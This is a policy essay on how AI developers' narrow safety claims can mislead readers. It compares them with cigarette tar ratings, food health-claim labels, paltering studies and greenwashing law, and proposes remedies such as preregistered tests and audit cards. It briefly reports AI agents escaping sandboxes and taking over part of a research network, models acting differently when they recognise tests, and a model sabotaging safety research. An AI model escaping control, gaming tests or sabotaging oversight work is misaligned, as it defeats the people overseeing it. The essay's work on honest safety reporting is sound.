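Lawyers usually give companies different advice. A 2025 article in the National Law Review recommended that companies keep statements about AI accurate and always attach "meaningful cautionary language" to predictions. Cautionary language is easy to add and gives some legal protection, but it often gives readers very little information. A warning that "no safeguard is perfect" would have been true of OpenAI's sandboxes in December, but it would not have led anyone to ask whether agents could get out through the software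 service. Limiting the claim to released products would have been just as easy and would have removed much of the basis for the deception charge, but the public would have known no more about the tests.

The case for companies staying silent looks stronger after this autumn's lawsuits, because plaintiffs have used candid statements as evidence. OpenAI told the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control, and the number is now in the opening pages of the complaint. In a separate suit filed in November, four nonprofit groups asked a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites the statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that there is about a 25% chance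 of AI going "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups argue that the companies have been frank about these dangers and carried on regardless, not that they hid them.

Anthropic gave the second warning in a registration statement, a document that a company files before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue if such a document leaves out an important risk, so a developer may have to disclose a danger that critics later quote against it. SB 53 also limits silence by requiring developers to publish a framework. But neither rule clearly required OpenAI to tell the public in June that agents had taken over part of its research network, and OpenAI did not do so until after Hugging Face had announced its break-in.

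OpenAI disclosed the intrusion within about a day of connecting it to its own agents, before any court was involved, even though SB 53 apparently didn't require disclosure. Hugging Face was already investigating and would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI, which had shown up in its records. An incident that no outsider has noticed is a harder test of a company's willingness to disclose. In July, KQED pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed containment failures, and that nobody could tell whether the others had had none or had not disclosed them.

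Liability for misleading statements seems most likely to lead companies to make narrower claims and stay silent about whatever no law requires them to reveal. It leads to clearer claims mainly when a developer has to address a subject and knows that somebody will check what it says. California's nuisance claim works differently because it concerns what OpenAI did rather than how OpenAI described it, so a stronger sandbox would have helped the company against that claim, but better wording would not have.

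## What readers take from precise claims: cigarettes, food labels and summaries

A company that narrows its claims to avoid lawsuits may still leave readers with the same false belief that broader claims would. Researchers have studied this problem outside AI for decades, most thoroughly with cigarettes. From 1966 to 2008, the FTC generally did not object when American cigarette makers advertised how much tar and nicotine each brand yielded in a standard test. The figures accurately reported the test results, but they misled smokers.

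### How the tar test worked

A machine drew a two-second, 35-milliliter puff from a cigarette once a minute until it burned down to a set length. Technicians then weighed the tar and nicotine the machine had collected. In the Federal Register (2008), the FTC explained that it wanted a standard figure for comparing brands, because most health officials in 1966 believed that less tar could mean less lung cancer. It never meant the test to imitate real smoking, which no test could do at the time. The FTC also barred advertisers from using the figures to suggest a health benefit.

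Clyde Ogg, who developed the test, told the FTC that the figures would show a smoker which of two brands gave more tar "if he smokes the two in the same manner". The Department of Justice quotes this remark in its Supreme Court brief in *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good*. But smokers did not smoke the two in the same manner. They are addicted to nicotine, and when they switch to a weaker cigarette they tend to take larger, deeper or more frequent puffs until they get their usual dose. Researchers call this *compensation*. Because the ratio of tar to nicotine in smoke is fairly constant, these smokers also get their usual dose of tar.

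Cigarette makers designed their products with compensation in mind. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001), they put tiny ventilation holes in the paper around the filter, where the machine left them open but a smoker's lips or fingers could easily cover them. If the holes let in as much air as smoke, the machine's 35-milliliter puff contains only 17.5 milliliters of smoke, which roughly halves the rating. A smoker who covers the holes gets the full 35 milliliters, and so does one who leaves them open but takes a puff twice as large. Makers could lower the rating as far as they liked by adding or enlarging holes.

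Average tar ratings fell by more than 60% over about 50 years, but the National Cancer Institute concluded that the disease risks of smoking had not fallen with them. A few holes in a cigarette can make it yield less tar in a test than in use, just as an AI model can behave differently when it recognizes a test.

The ratings sometimes had some value. *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake* compares the nicotine yields printed on Japanese packets with smokers' levels of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine.

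| Nicotine yield on the packet | Intake that the yield implies | Intake measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9–2.4 mg (average 1.1) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2–0.8 mg (average 0.5) | About half | 76% |
| 0.1 mg | 9% | 53% |

These smokers took in less nicotine from the weaker brands, so the ratings on the packets ranked the brands correctly but greatly exaggerated the differences. Some of the difference in intake may have come from the smokers rather than the cigarettes, because those who chose the weakest brands were more inclined to quit and may have smoked less anyway. The National Cancer Institute cites other studies that found little or no relationship between a brand's rating and the nicotine its smokers absorbed.

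### What smokers believed and what the makers knew

Cigarette makers gave low-rated brands names such as "Light" and "Ultra Light". *Smokers' beliefs about “Light” and “Ultra Light” cigarettes*, by Shiffman, Pillitteri and colleagues, reports a 1999 telephone survey of 2,120 daily smokers in the United States. On average, the smokers thought Lights reduced the health risk by 25% and Ultra Lights by 33%. Smokers were more likely to think these cigarettes were safer if they thought they delivered less tar and, separately, if they found them less harsh. Smokers who checked the claim against their own experience would therefore have thought it was right.

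The National Cancer Institute reports that the makers aimed these brands at smokers who were thinking of quitting. The false belief gave those smokers a reason not to quit, which could be worse than a poor choice between brands.

The FTC challenged some advertisements that used accurate test results. In the 1980s it objected to the rating for Barclay cigarettes, because smokers' mouths squeezed shut ventilation channels that stayed open in the testing machine. An appeals court agreed that the advertising, "although literally true", was "inherently deceptive". In 1995 the FTC acted against American Tobacco for implying that ten packs of Carlton would give a smoker less tar than one pack of another brand, which was true only of the tar measured by the machine.

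The FTC did not know how much the makers had already learned. According to the Department of Justice, a vice president of Philip Morris wrote in 1967 that the machine data "appear to be erroneous and misleading" because smokers took larger puffs. By 1974 the company had a device that could copy how an individual smoked. A 1975 report based on this device found that people took in as much smoke from Marlboro Lights as from ordinary Marlboros. When the FTC asked about compensation in 1983, Philip Morris did not mention this work and argued that the subject was irrelevant. In 1998 Philip Morris and three other companies told the FTC that compensation was only "hypothesized".

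The government wrote that brief to support smokers who were suing the company, so it is not neutral. But it quotes the company's own documents, and a federal judge had ruled in 2006 that the leading tobacco companies knew low-tar cigarettes were no less harmful.

This is clear evidence of relocation. The number was exact and true, but for decades Philip Morris concealed a result that would have changed readers' conclusions.

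Health officials had also made an honest mistake. In 1967 advice that the Department of Justice quotes, government scientists considered whether people who switched to low-tar brands would compensate by smoking more cigarettes or smoking each one further down. They found evidence that, by and large, people did not. They don't seem to have considered that smokers might take larger puffs or cover the ventilation holes. Their finding was reassuring only about the kinds of compensation they had considered, much as a clean test result is reassuring only about the attacks that somebody tried.

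### What happened when the numbers disappeared

In November 2008 the FTC withdrew its guidance on the test and told advertisers to stop using phrases such as "per FTC Method". By then the FTC had issued a consumer alert warning people not to trust the figures, while advertisements implied that it endorsed them. Companies could still publish test results, but only if the claims were truthful, supported by evidence and not misleading.

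The four largest American cigarette makers had opposed the change. Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby", in which each company would measure tar its own way. The worry was reasonable, even though the company had hidden its own research. Manufacturers can design products to do well on a standard test or, if there isn't one, choose whichever test makes them look best, and AI developers can often do both.

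Some cigarette makers proposed keeping the figures and adding a disclaimer, such as Lorillard's "results may vary". The FTC said only that it was not convinced this would be adequate. Lorillard's wording would also have misled smokers, because it implied that some got more tar than the rating and others got less, when smokers of low-rated brands usually got more. A developer that knows its tests make a model look safer than it is would mislead readers in the same way if it wrote that "test results may differ from real use".

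In December 2008 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal law did not prevent smokers from suing under state laws against deception. Three people from Maine had accused Philip Morris of presenting light cigarettes as less harmful than they were. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules state law not preempted in light cigarettes case* (2008) quotes the majority as saying that the smokers still had to prove their claim.

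Congress then passed a law that effectively banned "light", "mild" and "low" from packs and advertisements from June 2010. *US smokers' beliefs, experiences and perceptions of different cigarette variants* (Yong, Borland and colleagues, 2016) used surveys from 2002 to 2013 to track smokers' beliefs. The belief that light cigarettes were less harmful became less common until about 2005, became more common again after 2006 and then leveled off. The ban had no clear effect. More than three years after it, 12% of smokers still thought their own brand was less harmful than others. The surveys covered only current smokers, so they missed anyone who had learned the truth and quit. The policies may therefore have worked better than these figures suggest.

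After the changes, smokers said they relied more on pack colors and on words such as "smooth" to tell how strong a cigarette was. In several countries, makers had replaced the banned words with "gold", "silver" and "blue". The cigarettes also still had ventilation holes, so they still felt milder. False beliefs did fall briefly when the UK and Australia banned similar words. Yong and colleagues attribute this mainly to public education campaigns that ran alongside the bans.

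This is another example of relocation, this time from words to colors. It also suggests that correcting a claim years later helps much less than getting it right at the start, because by then people have other reasons to believe it.

### Grading the evidence on food labels

The FTC doubted that a disclaimer could keep the tar figures from misleading smokers, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does rely on disclaimers for food labels. It sorts claims that a food reduces the risk of a disease into four levels by strength of evidence. Claims at the top level need no disclaimer, but those at the other three are *qualified health claims*, and the label must state how well science supports them.

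*Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products* gives an example of a top-level health claim and a qualified one. The top-level claim is that enough calcium throughout life, as part of a balanced diet, "may reduce the risk of osteoporosis". The qualified claim is that "very limited and preliminary evidence" suggests calcium supplements "may reduce the risk" of bowel polyps, and that the FDA has found little scientific evidence for this.

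The qualified claim has a frank disclaimer, but both claims contain the phrase "may reduce the risk", so a shopper who skips the disclaimer gets much the same message from each. To recognize the osteoporosis claim as the stronger one, even a careful shopper has to know that the absence of a disclaimer means the evidence is good, and the label does not explain this. Someone reading quickly might also take the FDA's name as an endorsement, as smokers could with the FTC's.

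The European Union and the UK avoid grading claims by allowing only those with strong scientific support, while the United States, Japan, Australia and New Zealand also allow weaker ones. *Nature of the evidence base and strengths, challenges and recommendations*, a position paper from the Academy of Nutrition Sciences, concludes from consumer studies that systems with more types of claim tend to confuse people rather than help them. It also calls for more evidence on whether qualified claims benefit consumers. Food companies benefit more clearly, because accepting weaker evidence lets them make more claims.

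Anthropic's August 2026 risk report uses a similar scale, with "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as separate grades. Someone with the whole report can compare the grades, but someone who comes across one of them in a news story has to guess, like the shopper, how strong "unlikely" is.

### Speakers and listeners judge the same words differently

The tobacco documents show what one company knew, but not how its staff judged their own statements. Rogers and colleagues studied this directly in experiments on paltering. They knew what the speaker was hiding and could measure what the listener believed.

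In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing. The buyer always planned to develop it commercially, but the sellers knew only that the buyer's company built homes. The researchers told the sellers to ask directly whether the buyer would develop the land commercially.

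Some buyers answered truthfully, some lied, and some paltered with a true statement, "We have only ever developed residential property before". After the negotiation, each seller opened an envelope that revealed the buyer's real plan.

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the reveal (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
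| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The true statement misled sellers almost as much as the lie did. Before the reveal, sellers who had heard the misleading statement trusted the buyer no less than sellers who had heard the truth. Afterward, sellers rated palterers about as dishonest as liars. The small difference was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could have missed a moderate one. An online version with 155 people also found no significant difference between palterers and liars.

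These sellers had asked the right question, as a specialist does who reads "novices" in a safety claim and asks about experts. But asking helps people only if they notice when the reply is about something else, and very few of the sellers did. The evasive answer sounded natural because the buyer's company built homes. An AI developer's good record might make an evasive answer sound natural in the same way.

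Speakers judge true but misleading answers less harshly than listeners do. In another experiment, 98 pairs negotiated over an online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers rated the buyers' honesty at 2.8 once they knew the facts. Of the buyers told to answer honestly, 20% paltered anyway, so some of them may have thought that a true but misleading answer counted as honest.

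Paltering also tempts people who would not lie. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people online to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start. When a buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems, one group could either admit the faults or lie. The other group could admit them or reply that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before in freezing weather. The lie gave an 80% chance of a sale, the palter 60% and the truth 30%. Although the palter was less likely than the lie to sell the car, 71% of the people who could palter did, compared with 55% of those who could lie.

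Most of the evidence comes from people playing roles for small payments, and many more people work on a system card than on a chat message. Even so, the evidence suggests that a developer's staff are poor judges of whether their own statement misleads, because they will mostly ask whether it is true. But the participants who misled others with true statements did not think they had been perfectly honest. When 258 people rated the same misleading reply about a car, those who had played the seller gave themselves 3.4 out of 7 for ethics, and those who had played the buyer gave the seller 2.5.

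The same paper contains a survey of 184 executives, which is less useful here. Many Co-Authors' page *Living #49* records who collected the paper's data. On it, three of Francesca Gino's four co-authors say she helped collect data only for that survey, and the fourth does not know. Readers who would rather not rely on data that Gino handled can ignore the survey and still use the experiments.

### Language models that drop the limits

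Many people will read a long safety report only through a language model's summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language model summaries keep the limits of a finding. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, 4,300 of abstracts from science and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles.

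They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can turn a finding about particular people into one about a whole category, put a past result into the present tense, or turn a finding into advice. Suppose a developer writes, "M did not help the 40 novices in our trial." The first two changes produce "M does not help novices", and the third might produce "Developers can release M."

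Some of the real examples are also about safety. According to one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT's summary was that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. According to another abstract, an operation was safe and could succeed in patients with a severe circulation problem and no other surgical options. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, summarized it as "a safe and effective treatment option".

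The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion, and how many of newer models' summaries of those abstracts did.

| Text | Ordinary request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
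| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy usually made broad conclusions more likely. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds of one, though it seems to have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies may work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. A setting that makes a model's output less random cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

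Their own paper shows how easily a qualification can be lost. They write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain broad conclusions. That figure is an odds ratio, and the share of texts with such conclusions rose only about four- or fivefold. They also write that they did not observe the tendency in Claude models, because the differences were not statistically significant. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share was twice that of the abstracts and only one percentage point below that of ChatGPT-4.5, whose difference was just significant. The paper treats the lack of a significant difference as the absence of a tendency, a mistake that readers of safety tests need to avoid.

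The measure also counts some harmless changes, since the present tense is often justified, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported each broader conclusion. The results describe models from 2023 to early 2025, so they don't establish the rates for current models. Still, a summary can be fluent, mostly correct and broader than its source, and a reader cannot tell that it is broader without checking the original.

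### Would expert readers do better?

None of these studies tested people reading AI safety claims, so applying them to the specialists who study system cards takes some judgment. Experts are probably better at noticing limits that a text states. Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries of 100 medical articles that specialists had written for other doctors. Broad conclusions were not significantly more common in these summaries than in the articles, while the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. An AI researcher who reads "did not help novices" in a system card is similarly unlikely to report that the model helps nobody.

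Experts did much worse with tar ratings. The public health authorities who recommended low-tar cigarettes in the 1960s knew that a machine had produced the figures, but Philip Morris had not told them what it had found about its own customers. Expertise helps readers interpret a qualifier on the page, but it helps much less when only the developer has the relevant fact. The cigarette case is therefore most relevant to models that developers use internally and outsiders cannot test.

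Readers' motives may matter as well as their knowledge. Many smokers wanted a reason to believe they could cut their risk without quitting. A company that has built its products on an AI model, or a government that wants the economic benefits of AI, may be just as willing to accept a reassuring reading of a safety claim.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could tell one group that a model, M, "is safe", a second that "M did not help novices complete task T", and a third the same claim as the second plus "We did not test experts." They would then ask everyone how likely M is to help a graduate student with T. If the second group gave a lower figure than the first, the qualifier would have made the claim more reassuring. If only the third group gave a higher figure than the first, the useful part of a precise claim would be its statement of what the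 developer did not test. Running the experiment on specialists and the public, with both summaries and the original text, would show who benefits from the extra precision.

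## Rules that could keep scoped claims honest

A reader who notices every qualifier in a safety claim still can't tell how many tests the developer ran before choosing which one to report, and that number can matter more than the wording.

### One pass out of five

Suppose a safe model passes any test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one passes with probability 0.3. The tests are independent, and a reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The developer then publishes a true sentence, "The model passed a test for dangerous behavior."

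If the developer chose one test in advance and would have published the result either way, the reader's belief that the model is safe should rise to:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

Now suppose the developer may run five tests and report any one that the model passes. It can publish the sentence unless the model fails all five. The probability of that is 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999 for a safe model and 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83193 for an unsafe one, so the reader's belief should rise only to:

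0.99999 / (0.99999 + 0.83193) ≈ 55%

The same sentence is now very weak evidence, because a developer with an unsafe model could publish it 83% of the time.

If the reader then learns that the model failed the other four tests, the probability that it is safe falls to about 0.1%. A safe model passes exactly one of the five tests with probability 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00045, and an unsafe one does so with probability 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.36015. The probability that the model is safe is therefore 0.00045 / (0.00045 + 0.36015).

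The same arithmetic gives the belief that each full set of results would support.

| Passes out of five | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Belief that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 33% | 2.8% | 92% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 13% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 31% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.045% | 36% | 0.1% |

Selective publication therefore also hurts developers with safe models. A safe model passes at least four of the tests 92% of the time. Its developer would usually do much better by publishing all the results, including any failure, than by publishing one pass that readers suspect the developer picked.

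Real tests often overlap. If a model that fails one test tends to fail the others, a developer gains less by picking among them, but five passes also prove less.

### Why readers should assume the worst

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that skeptical readers can, in theory, force companies to disclose everything. Suppose readers know that a developer ran five tests and can prove its results at no cost. A developer with four or five passes will publish them all, because that raises readers' belief from 55% to 92%. Readers then infer that anyone who still writes only "passed a test" had at most three passes, and their belief drops to about 9%. Developers with three passes then publish too, since their full results support 36%. Belief in the remaining developers, who had one or two passes, falls to about 1%, so those with two publish as well. Readers then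 know that a developer who publishes only the sentence had a single pass.

Economists call this *unraveling*. If it worked for AI, rules about selective reporting would be unnecessary, but readers of a system card rarely know how many tests the developer ran. A developer that ran only one test therefore looks the same as one with four failures to hide. A reader who thought these two cases equally likely should estimate about 63%. Publishing details can also help attackers or competitors, which gives developers an innocent explanation for silence.

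Readers also have to be skeptical enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which one player could reveal private information to another or keep quiet. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other player to react, and on average they guessed right. Without repeated feedback, many of the receiving players were not skeptical enough of silence. Readers of system cards get very little feedback, because they seldom find out what a developer left out.

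The developer with five tests, however, does publish a real result, but one that it has picked. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied this in an experiment where senders held evidence, graded from A to D, about whether a hidden state was high or low. They could show a receiver one or three pieces, and had exactly that many, 10 or 50 to choose from. Senders couldn't fake evidence, but they earned more when the receiver thought the state was high.

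Receivers who saw a single A put the chance of a high state at 82% on average if the sender had only one piece of evidence, and at 64% if the sender had picked it from 50. Receivers understood that senders with 50 pieces had selected what to show, but they lowered their guesses by only about two-thirds as much as the senders' behavior warranted. When senders showed three pieces, the correlation between receivers' guesses and the truth was 0.59 without selection and 0.15 when senders picked from 50.

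Receivers misjudged silence about as badly as they misjudged selected evidence, but senders with plenty of evidence didn't need to stay silent. Senders with one piece of evidence withheld it about a third of the time, while those who could pick one piece from 50 sent an empty message only twice in 540 rounds. The receivers knew exactly how much evidence the sender had. Readers of AI safety claims probably do worse because they don't know this.

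Some senders refused to mislead. When senders could show three of 50 pieces of evidence, 17% of them tended to show bad evidence if the state was low. This group earned about 51 points on average, compared with 65 for senders who always showed their best evidence. This is a good argument for rules that apply to every developer, because a developer that volunteers bad results may lose out to competitors that don't.

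A rule that only requires developers to publish some evidence would not help much because, as Farina and colleagues point out, senders with a lot of evidence already publish as much as they can and choose the best of it. Requiring more evidence could help more, but less so when developers can run many tests. If the developer in the first example has to show three passes out of five, belief rises to 86%, but if it can run 20 tests and show three passes, belief falls back to 51%. Farina and colleagues write that showing more evidence always helps receivers, but in the experiment, when senders picked from 50 pieces, receivers' guesses were no more accurate with three pieces than with one. A useful rule therefore has to limit the number of tests or require developers to disclose it.

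### Tests that the developer can't pick afterward

The most direct remedy is to set the tests before anyone knows the results. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publicly register in advance which results would indicate a substantial increase in risk. Developers could still change their minds as they learned more, but readers would be able to see the change.

Developers may not want to publish a list of the dangerous-capability tests they plan to run. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) mentions one solution in a proposed set of reporting questions, which is to publish a *hash* of the plan. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one word produces a different code. The developer publishes the hash before testing and later shows the plan to an auditor, who recalculates the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the plan.

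Secret registration leaves a loophole, because a developer could register five plans and show the auditor only the one that went well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar case in which researchers run three trials and publish only the one with positive results. A numbered public register would close the loophole if the developer had to account for every entry. In the three-trial case, readers could then see that two trials were missing, even if they knew nothing else about them.

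Fixing a test in advance doesn't make it a good test. If an unsafe model would pass with probability 0.85 instead of 0.3, a pass raises belief that the model is safe to only 51%, however early the developer registered the test. A developer can also keep the test fixed and retrain an unsafe model after each failure until it passes. If the retraining makes the model no safer, it has the same 83% chance of passing within five rounds. The developer can then truthfully write that the released model passed a test fixed in advance. *Evaluation Cards* would expose this with a question about whether the developer ran the test on earlier versions and did not report it. Holding back one test until training is over would also help, as long as the developer runs it only once.

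Letting outsiders choose the tests gives the developer less control, and the outsiders may think of harms that the developer missed. But they need time and access to the model, and experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) say that developers grant access to their private models voluntarily. A rigid list of tests can also be harmful, whoever chooses it. If staff discover a new danger partway through testing, they should test for it and label the result as an addition to the plan.

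### Required fields

A reporting standard requires developers to disclose details they would rather omit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out the standard that Reed and colleagues later applied to three model reports. It gives the example of a developer that reports results only from a model with its safeguards on. Requiring developers to state whether the safeguards were on would make that choice visible.

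STREAM is mostly about the test itself, while the *audit card* that Staufer and colleagues propose is about the circumstances around it. An audit card covers six subjects:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the result will be out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- who selected and paid them
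- who reviewed their work, and how readers can report errors

It also asks for the auditors' reasons, assumptions and limitations throughout.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on these nine items, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on limitations (1.30) and on what the auditors evaluated (1.25), but very badly on access and resources (0.35) and on selection and payment (0.15). None explained when its results would be out of date. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only eight called for information about selection and payment, and only two for information about access and resources.

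These omissions can change how much a result means. "Independent experts found no serious risk" could describe the work of an outside team that had two days and no access to a version of the model with its safeguards off, or of a team that had two months and full access. The first team's result is much weaker evidence that the risk is low.

Required fields do little to prevent selective reporting unless one of them covers it. A developer could fill in every field of an audit card for the only test its model passed. *Evaluation Cards* does better by including questions about evaluations the developer did not report and any legal or strategic reasons for withholding them. This still depends on the developer answering honestly, and Staufer and colleagues concede that outsiders will find the answers hard to verify.

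Filling in the fields also takes time, which smaller auditing groups may not have, and makes reports longer. The interviewed experts said policymakers have little time and read such reports only at a high level. Extra fields may therefore help specialists a good deal but go unread by policymakers.

The worst drawback is that a completed form looks like evidence of safety. An audit card can earn full marks for stating that nobody reviewed the work and justifying why, since the marks are for disclosure, not quality. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes a score out of 100 for safety documents. Capability evidence counts for 14 points, so a document with none could still score 86. Samadi sees the problem and wants reviewers to state their confidence in the evidence separately from the score. But a developer would probably quote the 86 in a headline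 and leave out the confidence rating.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* argues that disclosure rules should target real safety outcomes rather than lists of metrics. That is sensible, but regulators can check whether a developer filled in a field much more easily than whether the answer made anyone safer.

### A list of what the developer did not test

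A statement such as "We did not test experts" removes the implication that experts are no more dangerous than novices, so the developer can no longer benefit from readers assuming it. The statement is also easy to add, because it requires no new tests and reveals no results.

There is some evidence that readers won't supply this caution themselves. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes an experiment in which senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. Senders revealed more bad news because they expected receivers to become suspicious if they disclosed only one of the two, but receivers did not become more suspicious. So if a developer reports on novices and says nothing about experts, many readers probably won't notice unless the report points out the omission.

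The list should distinguish between "we did not test this", "we tested this and are not publishing the result" and "this does not apply to our model", which look alike to outsiders. Otherwise, a developer could put a bad result under a vague heading such as "outside the scope of this report".

A long list of omissions may also do harm. If a developer discloses that nobody has tested a model's safeguards in Swahili, attackers learn which language to try. If it lists 200 omissions, most readers will skip them all, including the two that matter. The developer could put those two beside the headline claim and the rest in an appendix, but that gives it another choice to make in its own favor. Even a list that looks complete will leave out any gaps that nobody has thought of.

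### Independent review

An outside reviewer can look for results that a developer left out, which is why METR's reviews of Anthropic were so informative. To find failed tests that the report omits, the reviewer needs to see the record of every test the developer ran as well as a draft of the report.

Review is also useful when a developer has disclosed everything but put the bad news where few people will see it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes a Norwegian research center's review, which used only public documents. According to the system card, UK government testers found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The new model was also worse at blocking malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling risks of self-harm. The reviewers say that Anthropic reported these declines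 quietly, under a reassuring headline, and that OpenAI did something comparable with GPT-5.5.

Simula's summary does not give the rates behind "seven times", so the increase could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. The reviewers also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, which depend on Anthropic's internal tools or on settings it doesn't offer to the public. A reviewer without private access can therefore criticize how a developer presents its results but can't check many of them.

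A reviewer with private access usually has to accept redactions. Samadi suggests giving partial credit for a redaction if the developer explains what it withheld and why, and readers can still follow the rest of the argument. That seems too generous when the withheld part is the main evidence. The reviewer should also state whether the hidden material makes the developer's case stronger or weaker, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring examples.

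Readers then have to trust the reviewer, who may depend on the developer for future access. A thorough review may also take so long that the developer releases its next model first.

| Remedy | Choice it takes from the developer | Choice it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing tests in advance | Picking a test after seeing the results | Registering an easy test | The plan may miss dangers that staff discover later |
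| Letting outsiders choose tests | Picking the tests at all | How much access to give | Time and secrecy |
| Required reporting fields | Staying silent about methods and conflicts of interest | Which tests to describe, unless a field asks about all of them | Length, and a false air of completeness |
| Listing what was not tested | Letting readers assume that the tests covered more | Whether to run the missing tests | Length, and hints for attackers |
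| Independent review with disclosed redactions | Leaving out bad results unnoticed | What the reviewer may see and publish | Readers have to trust the reviewer |

A public register that gives the number of tests and the outcome of each seems to offer the most benefit for the effort. It could fit on a page and need not reveal how any test works. It would show when only one test out of five was passed, which neither a list of untested risks nor a detailed account of the successful test would do. But it can't reveal a danger that nobody wrote a test for, so it works best if outsiders can add entries.

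### What environmental advertising rules add

None of these remedies restricts how a developer summarizes its results. A developer could register its tests, publish every result and still say "our model is safe". Regulators of environmental advertising have dealt with a similar problem for years, because a seller can use a true fact about one part of a product to make the whole product sound green.

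The US FTC's Green Guides explain how the agency applies its general rules on deception to environmental claims. The 2012 edition tells sellers to make clear whether a claim covers the product, its packaging or only part of either, unless this is obvious. It also warns against exaggerating small improvements. In one example, a manufacturer raises the recycled content of a rug from 2% to 3% and labels it "50% more recycled content than before." The label is accurate, but the FTC considers it likely to mislead.

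The European Union goes further in *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which amends its consumer protection laws. The directive prohibits claims about a whole product or business that are true of only one part or aspect, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *Are you ready to empower consumers for the green transition* (2026). A company can't say a product is "made with recycled material", for example, if only the packaging is.

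The two systems differ in what a regulator has to prove. The Green Guides are guidance, so the FTC has to show that a particular advertisement is likely to mislead people. The EU has put whole-product claims on a list of practices that are always unfair, so a regulator needs to show only that the claim is broader than the facts, not what readers took it to mean.

A similar rule would work well for some AI safety claims. It would catch a developer that had tested only for biological weapons but announced that its model was far from the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would also have caught DeepMind's claim that a model "could not cause severe harm", since the argument for that claim was only about scheming. In both cases, a regulator could compare the claim with the tests without surveying readers.

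But a company can comply by narrowing the claim. "Packaging made from recycled material" is legal even if the product inside is highly polluting. Similarly, "M did not help novices" would be legal even if M helped experts a great deal. The rule stops a headline from claiming more than the evidence supports, but it doesn't require anyone to gather more evidence.

The directive has applied since September 27, 2026, according to *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force* (Segal, 2026). It also bans sustainability labels that companies award themselves and vague terms such as "environmentally friendly" when used without proof. National authorities enforce it. In Ireland, the Department of Enterprise gives this job to the consumer protection commission. The European Environmental Bureau, a campaign group, welcomed the rules in *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*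 but urged governments to apply them promptly. By early December the rules had been in force for only about ten weeks, too short a time to tell whether companies' claims had become more accurate or only less common.

The EU's greenwashing rules already have a serious gap. In August, Gros (2026) reported in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies would no longer be able to make unfounded claims but would have no clear way to prove a claim was true. A companion law on green claims was supposed to help, but Segal reports that the EU effectively paused it in 2025 over concerns about the burden on small businesses. AI regulators could easily make the same mistake. If they punish unsupported safety claims without explaining what counts as support, careful developers may say less.

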